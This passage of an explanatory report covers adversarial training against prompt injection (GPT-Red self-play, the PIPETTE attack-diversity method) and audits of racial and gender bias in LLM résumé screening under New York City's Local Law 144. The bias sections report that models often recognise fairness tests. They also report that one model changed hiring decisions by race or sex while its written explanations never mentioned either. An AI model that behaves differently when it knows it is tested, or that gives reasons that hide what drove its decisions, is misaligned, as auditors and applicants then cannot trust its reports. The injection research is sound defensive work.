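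The comparison also understates the total effect of this kind of training, because OpenAI had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on its earlier models. GPT-5.1 is a better baseline in this respect, since its training included no self-play. It resisted 5.2% of direct injections in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so some of the improvement may have causes other than GPT-Red.

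GPT-5.6's failure rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Human attacks saved from the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong indirect injections, datasets and a domain kept out of training | Between 11% and almost 50% |

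The 0.05% in the first result applies to the type of attack that GPT-Red practiced most and that GPT-5.6 trained against, not to injections in general. The saved human attacks are a static test. The last row is the best evidence of how GPT-5.6 handles injections unlike those in its training. For that row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each main area and the entire field of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Some of these failures may be grading errors, but the rates are far above 0.05%.

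The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who made 17 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI tested the model without its products' other safeguards, which would block some attacks.

OpenAI says that the robustness training left all normal capabilities unaffected and that it tested both general ability and false refusals, but it published no scores for either in the announcement or the paper. Comparing GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks would have given stronger evidence. The reward does discourage the simplest failure, abandoning the user's task, because a defender that does this gets no reward.

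Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and jailbreaks. Its training did include some of each, and it learned, for example, to hide an instruction in a picture of a receipt. But the published results mostly cover single text injections, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists these other attacks.

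### When more attacks give a weaker defense

An attacker rewarded for every success has little incentive to try new attacks once it finds one that works. Wallace and colleagues saw this in early experiments with one defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses helped. When they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, attacks that beat one model often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Their other evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse comes mostly from reading examples.

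In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repetitive attacks affect the defense. They used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect injections that worked on two small open models during 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on recorded good behavior.

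They tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training, two of them adaptive. The table gives the number of tasks in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model. It also includes PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning |
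|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| PISmith | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| PIPETTE | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defense than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. This result compares the two training sets with each other, so it doesn't mean that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) brought the result to a wider audience in November 2026.

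The evidence against PISmith is also fairly thin. Only one of the four differences is large (19 against 11), and the other three are of one or two tasks. As Zorz points out, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

PIPETTE's results are more convincing because it gave the strongest defense in all four comparisons. It also collected the most injections (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

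#### Measuring and rewarding variety

RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these work on the wording of an attack. An attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick. PIPETTE tries to measure the trick itself. An LLM first describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program turns each description into a list of numbers, which becomes one column of a matrix X. It then looks for a small set of basic strategies D that can be combined to reproduce the descriptions, by minimizing

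½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The matrix Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term measures the error in reproducing the descriptions, and the second favors using only a few strategies for each one. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

When the attacker writes a new injection, another LLM rates how fully the known strategies explain it, and the program converts the rating to a score c between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is s(1 − c), where s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A known strategy in new words has a c close to 1, so it gets almost no extra reward, and strange text that doesn't work gets none.

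The researchers used the same kind of score to measure how well each collection explained a separate set of injections. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60. This supports the idea that the older programs kept repeating themselves, but it doesn't prove that repetition caused the weaker defenses, because the collections also differed in size and in how the programs gathered them.

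*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made an attacker more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

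#### Keeping the agent useful

Standard adversarial training reduced utility even with better attacks. Before adversarial training, with no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of 97 ordinary tasks and Llama completed 40%. After standard training on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections, Qwen completed 49% to 61% and Llama 15% to 30%. Training on PIPETTE's attacks with the same methods caused a smaller drop, but both models still completed fewer tasks than before.

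He and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent gets 1 if it completes the user's task without following the injected instructions and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task therefore gets the same score as one that sends the attacker a password. The score also doesn't identify which step was wrong.

Their own training method adds a score for each token that the agent writes:

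log [p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it)].

The score is positive if the token is more likely when the prompt tells the model to ignore the injection, and negative if it is more likely when the prompt tells the model to obey it. The developer can calculate the score during training because they know where the injection is. The method also trains the agent to look for instructions in the data it has just read, and to check that each action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen completed 65% of the ordinary tasks and Llama 41%, and neither lost utility on this test.

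The researchers also applied the full method to two larger models and tested three of the four against adaptive attacks, with up to 250 attempts per task. These are the success rates of the stronger of two attacks on the same 40 tasks:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to prioritize a developer's instructions over text from tools, but it was still the easiest model to hijack before the extra training. The extra training reduced the share of these attacks in which Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task from 97.5% to 90%.

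The attacks used an LLM with only 4 billion parameters and no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. He and colleagues did not test an attacker with a stronger model and knowledge of the defense, who would probably succeed more often.

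## Audits of language models that screen job applicants

A screening tool can score applicants differently because of their names, even if it ignores every instruction hidden in a résumé. Adversarial training and differential privacy don't address this, so researchers and employers test for it with bias audits. Researchers most often give a model pairs of résumés that differ only in one detail that suggests the applicant's race or sex.

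### How a paired-résumé audit works

Economists developed the method to test human employers, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications. Kline, Rose and Walters did this with about 83,000 applications to large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied their design to 14 language models:

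1. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicant profiles for each.
2. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. One had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
3. They showed the model one profile at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.
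4. They subtracted the share of yeses for Black names from the share for White names, then estimated how much that gap could vary by chance.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,200 pairs and gets these decisions:

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: interview** | 1,057 | 47 |
| **White name: reject** | 23 | 73 |

The model accepts 1,104 of the White-named applicants (92%) and 1,080 of the Black-named ones (90%), a gap of two points. The gap comes entirely from the 70 pairs with different decisions. The model accepts only the White-named applicant in 47 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 23, and (47 − 23)/1,200 is 2%. The standard error is about √(47 + 23)/1,200, or 0.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

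The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how often the two decisions in a pair differ. If they differ in a share d of pairs and the true gap is g, an auditor needs about 7.85 × d/g² pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-3.5's decisions differed in 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 1,140 pairs, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,550. Llama 3.1 8B's decisions differed in 15% of pairs, so detecting a two-point gap would take about 3,000.

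Pairing lets the audit use far fewer résumés. With unrelated résumés in the two groups, detecting the gap in the example would take about 3,200 résumés per group. However, the formula holds only for independent pairs, and four pairs written for one advertisement are not independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements when they calculated their confidence intervals.

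### Recent models often favor women and Black applicants

Gao and colleagues tested each of the 14 models on 24,024 race pairs and 13 of them on 48,048 gender pairs. The table shows eight models. A positive number means the model favored White or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could easily explain.

| Model | Release | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points |
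|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.4* | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.1* | +0.1* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White or male applicants. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also suggest that the newest models are becoming neutral, as GPT-5.4-mini did. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants.

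The reversal probably comes from post-training, the fine-tuning stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suspected this after finding that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested it directly by giving 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations, with each candidate's group stated explicitly. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

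In the ten models that were available both before and after post-training, the advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The percentages are large partly because the starting effects were small. By the paper's figures, the advantage for women rose from about 3% to 13%, and the disability penalty from about 3% to 8%.

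Some of this growth may reflect the models' choices becoming less random, rather than a change in attitude toward any group. The base models barely responded to qualifications either, so their choices were close to random. Post-training raised the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than these weights did, while the disability penalty grew less and so shrank relative to them.

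In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less bias in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three closed ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, with a confidence interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher.

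That interval rules out an average gap of two points across the five models, though one model could still have a larger gap that the average doesn't show. The audit used only 12 base profiles in each field, so its results may not hold for very different résumés.

### Why audits disagree

The same model can favor different groups in different tasks. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names, work histories, education and skills at random, rather than using matched pairs, so that qualifications would average out across groups. Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored men in interview decisions.

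Part of the difference may come from asking for a score instead of a yes or no, but the studies also used different résumés and prompts. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a more direct conflict between two earlier studies, which tested the same version of GPT-3.5 but disagreed about whether it had any racial or gender bias.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model, including GPT-4o-mini, gave the male versions a higher average, by 1% to 3%. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' interview test, in which GPT-4o-mini favored women.

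But the résumés in the salary study also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. The researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate in three of four models. When it described a senior expert with fairness training, they raised it in only one.

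#### Combined race and gender

An audit that tests race and gender separately can miss bias against a group defined by both. An and colleagues found these differences from White men's scores:

| Group | Difference in score | Change in chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

The average gap between Black and White applicants was 0.07 points, because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower ones. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered four more models. All five models favored women, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men, according to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

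The systems tested in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) favored White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Wilson and Caliskan also found that Black men fared especially badly. The systems were embedding models, which rank résumés by their similarity to a job description and don't write answers, so the results may not apply to chat models.

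By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and gender. They stated applicants' race and gender explicitly, while the other studies signaled them through names, which also suggest other traits, such as social class. This difference in method could explain the different results, but none of these experiments varies only the way race and gender are indicated.

#### Wording, realism and the order of candidates

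Small changes in wording seem to matter less than the surrounding context. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions twice and found almost no effect on the gap between Black and White applicants when both groups were reviewed on the same applications. The gap had reversed in their first test, but that test used different applications for each group.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how realistic context affects bias in models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

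The effects of context were hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

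Vohra and Ravikiran's null result doesn't contradict this, because their prompts were short and contained no such company details. The newest models might still show large gaps in a realistic setting.

Models can also detect audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of a profile with different names and later asked what the request was for, it identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models ranked such copies as ties every time, even when the copies differed only in a hobby, so this test could not measure racial preference. The researchers so also compared candidates with different qualifications, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. With this design, the models identified the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

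In these disguised comparisons, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, roughly twice the largest racial effect, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. *Fragile preferences* found a far stronger effect of order in older models. When GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman, it picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time, but it chose the woman only 54.8% of the time. An auditor who always lists one group first would mistake this effect of order for bias.

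### Dialect and other signals that name tests miss

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models react to race when no name or label reveals it. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, some of them translations of each other, and asked what the writer was like.

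The models linked African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, going back to 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive stereotypes. Training on human feedback had apparently made the models' explicit statements about the group positive without removing the prejudice against its dialect.

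Newer models also show racial bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of standard English, by an average of 31 points.

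The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of short self-introductions, which probably contain more dialect features than most real applications. Some of the penalty could reflect conventions about formal writing, since the models rated the dialect versions far less professional in tone. But most models also rated the writers less intelligent, which those conventions don't justify. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that these models slightly favor Black applicants.

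Comparing texts side by side can make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the writing in matched tweets on 12 traits. Relative to the variation in its ratings, DeepSeek-V3's average gap between the dialects was about 52% larger when it rated both tweets together than when it rated them separately. Naming the dialects often widened the gap further. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) likewise found more bias when models were told that a person spoke a dialect than when they were only given text written in it.

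Post-training may help preserve prejudice against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, often rate text in that dialect lower.

Removing names from résumés doesn't eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored applicants who listed a historically Black college, even when the résumé had no name on it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open-weight models in which the prose of anonymized résumés revealed demographic identity.

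*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly one million résumé summaries that four models wrote for a later hiring decision. When the applicant's name changed, the facts stayed largely stable, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. These changes could help some members of a group and harm others, so the average gap between groups could be close to zero despite the bias.

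### Benchmarks and behavior in real tasks

Multiple-choice bias benchmarks are cheaper to run than résumé audits but narrower. In a typical question, the model might read that a man and a woman both applied for a nursing job and have to choose which of them was unqualified. The correct answer is "not enough information." A model can learn to give that answer and still treat men and women differently when it makes decisions.

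In an example cited by Keita and colleagues, Sorokovikova and colleagues tested models on three tasks in 2025. The models showed negligible bias in their benchmark answers and the most bias when giving advice on salary negotiation.

Developers have also audited assistants on open-ended requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed the user's name while keeping the request the same, then had another language model compare ChatGPT's answers. They found no overall difference in quality between groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Requests for stories produced more stereotypes than most other tasks. The audit tested how ChatGPT treats its own users, so a good result doesn't show that the same model would judge job applicants fairly.

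### What can follow an audit

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. All four worked well in simple tests, but none was reliable once the prompt included realistic context. For some combinations of model, context and instruction, interview rates differed by as much as 15 percentage points.

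Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's race or sex changed, but its written explanations never mentioned either. An employer reading them would see only ordinary reasons for each rejection.

A developer can also retrain the model. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same trait scores as its standard English version. This narrowed the gap between the two versions' scores for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The approach might work better with other training data, but these results give little reason to rely on it, and later fine-tuning could weaken any gain.

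Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal representation of race and gender while it runs. The edit changes the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent tokens inside the model. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic prompts about each group and average the vectors at each layer. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race or gender.
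2. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
3. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each vector v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u. This moves every applicant to the midpoint along u and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

Across four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the applicant's college was the only sign of race, although the researchers had found the direction using prompts that identified race more directly. An employer who uses a closed model through an API can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

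The effect of all three remedies on hiring accuracy is unknown. Karvonen and Marks tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points after the edit. In settings without bias, the share of applicants that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, but a model could accept the same share and choose worse applicants. Kondapally and colleagues' retraining experiment didn't involve hiring decisions. Measuring hiring accuracy would require a record of which applicants could do the job, which doesn't exist for fictitious applicants.

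### Which definition of fairness should an audit use?

Paired audits test for equal treatment, which requires the same decision for two people with the same qualifications. By this standard, favoring Black applicants is as much a failure as favoring White ones, as Gao and colleagues explicitly state. Someone who wants to offset discrimination elsewhere in hiring might disagree.

Equal treatment can also leave a harmful rule in place. A model that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their work history treats matched pairs identically, but it may reject far more women than men because women more often take time off to care for children. In the case of disability, Wang and colleagues point out that US law emphasizes reasonable accommodation, which can mean treating people differently so that they have a fair chance.

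An audit can instead compare selection rates across groups, as New York City's law on hiring tools requires with the impact ratio. This can detect the harm from the work-history rule, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which applicants were qualified. But selection rates can also differ because the groups' qualifications differ.

Auditors can also compare error rates, such as the share of qualified applicants that the tool rejects in each group. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) makes a related comparison using real applicants who had declared their race or gender, and argues that fair hiring needn't reduce accuracy. It is hard to find out who was qualified, because employers usually see the performance only of people they hired, and managers' ratings of those people may be biased.

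Equal selection rates and equal error rates often can't both hold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to work as electricians, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the required license. A tool that selects exactly those 70 people makes no errors for either group, but it selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.4. To select 35 people from each group, it would have to reject at least 15 licensed men and accept at least 15 unlicensed women.

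The conflict also affects imperfect tools. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants that the tool accepts, and f the share of unqualified applicants that it accepts. The group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for men and women, the difference between their selection rates is

(q_men − q_women) × (t − f).

When a screening tool has the same error rates for men and women, it selects both groups at the same rate only if the same share of each group is qualified or the tool accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones. For example, if 50% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified, a tool that accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones would select 45% of the men and 24% of the women.

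The choice of fairness definition therefore depends partly on why the groups differ. If fewer women have licenses because training programs turned them away, equal error rates would carry that exclusion into hiring. Equal selection rates would put more women into the job, but some would not yet be licensed. The employer could avoid that choice by paying for training, a remedy outside the screening model.

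## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The required audits normally compare outcomes for real applicants, whereas most research audits use fictitious résumés.

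### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It covers this software only when an employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion.

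The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. However, DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

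The employer must make sure the tool is audited, even if it bought the tool from a vendor. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors, so the company that needs the audit can choose its auditor.

The published summary must include the audit's date, the source of its data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one.

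The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Failing to notify applicants is a separate violation and would add to the total.

### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, the rates are 30% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, such as Black women. The law doesn't require any comparison by age or disability.

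US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold. But the rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and it doesn't account for sample size. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 60 of 200 women versus 80 of 200 men would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Selecting 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men gives the same ratio, but chance could easily explain that gap.

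Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. According to DCWP's guidance, the law doesn't require any specific action based on an audit's results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, but applicants could use the published ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim.

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio is this share divided by the highest group's share. The rule illustrates this with an invented tool that rates "culture fit":

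| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Asian applicants | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The combined category shows a much larger gap than sex or race alone, but its ratio is based on only 12 people. If two more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been about 0.56. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

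The median can also hide bias, because few employers interview exactly half their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law's definition doesn't cover theirs. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

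For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios were for race or for race and sex combined.

That can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' data, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Their reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 4% were low, that would average more than one per report. With so many comparisons, some low ratios will also occur by chance, especially in small groups.

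Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the rules forbid auditors from inferring it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

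In the earlier example, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, and with the men's rate still at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check. This limit is based on every unknown applicant belonging to the same group, which is unlikely. When they instead divided the unknown applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

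Some audits provided almost no information about the tool being audited. The rules allow invented or specially prepared test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so it could not have detected bias in the tool.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 had posted something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers who ignored the law entirely.

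DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received only two in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, only three were routed correctly. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline worked, an applicant who never received a notice might not know there was a tool to complain about.

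Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. DCWP promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to search routinely for unreported violations, saying it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

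The city does not appear to have changed the rules since. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2023 rule and guidance. The IT company claims in its post that DCWP issued its first real penalties in late 2025, but it names no employers or amounts, so this is weak evidence that enforcement has improved.

### How well the law fits language models

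An LLM that scores or ranks résumés can fall under the law, but an employer can avoid the audit by giving the score slightly less weight than another criterion. If a recruiter weights the LLM's score at 30%, experience at 35% and a skills test at 35%, the law doesn't cover the tool, even though its score could decide many close cases.

A tool that writes summaries of applicants may also fall outside the law. The rule's examples of simplified output are scores, tags, recommendations and rankings, and a paragraph describing an applicant isn't obviously any of these. Such a summary can still influence a recruiter, and Nghiem and colleagues found that the praise and criticism in LLM summaries sometimes changed with the applicant's name.

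The audit can also become outdated long before the year ends. The rules don't require a new audit when a vendor switches to a new model or an employer rewrites the prompt. Either change could matter a lot, since merely adding details about a company to the prompt brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version numbers.

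The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers and different kinds of jobs. This works poorly for an LLM if each employer gives it different instructions. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. It strongly favors one sex at each company, but in the combined data it selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 1.

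Even an accurate ratio doesn't show whether the tool treated a particular applicant fairly. The ratio would stay the same if the tool rejected 20 qualified women and accepted 20 unqualified women in their place. Also requiring matched-pair tests would catch some of this unfair treatment, and auditors could repeat the tests cheaply whenever the model or prompt changed.

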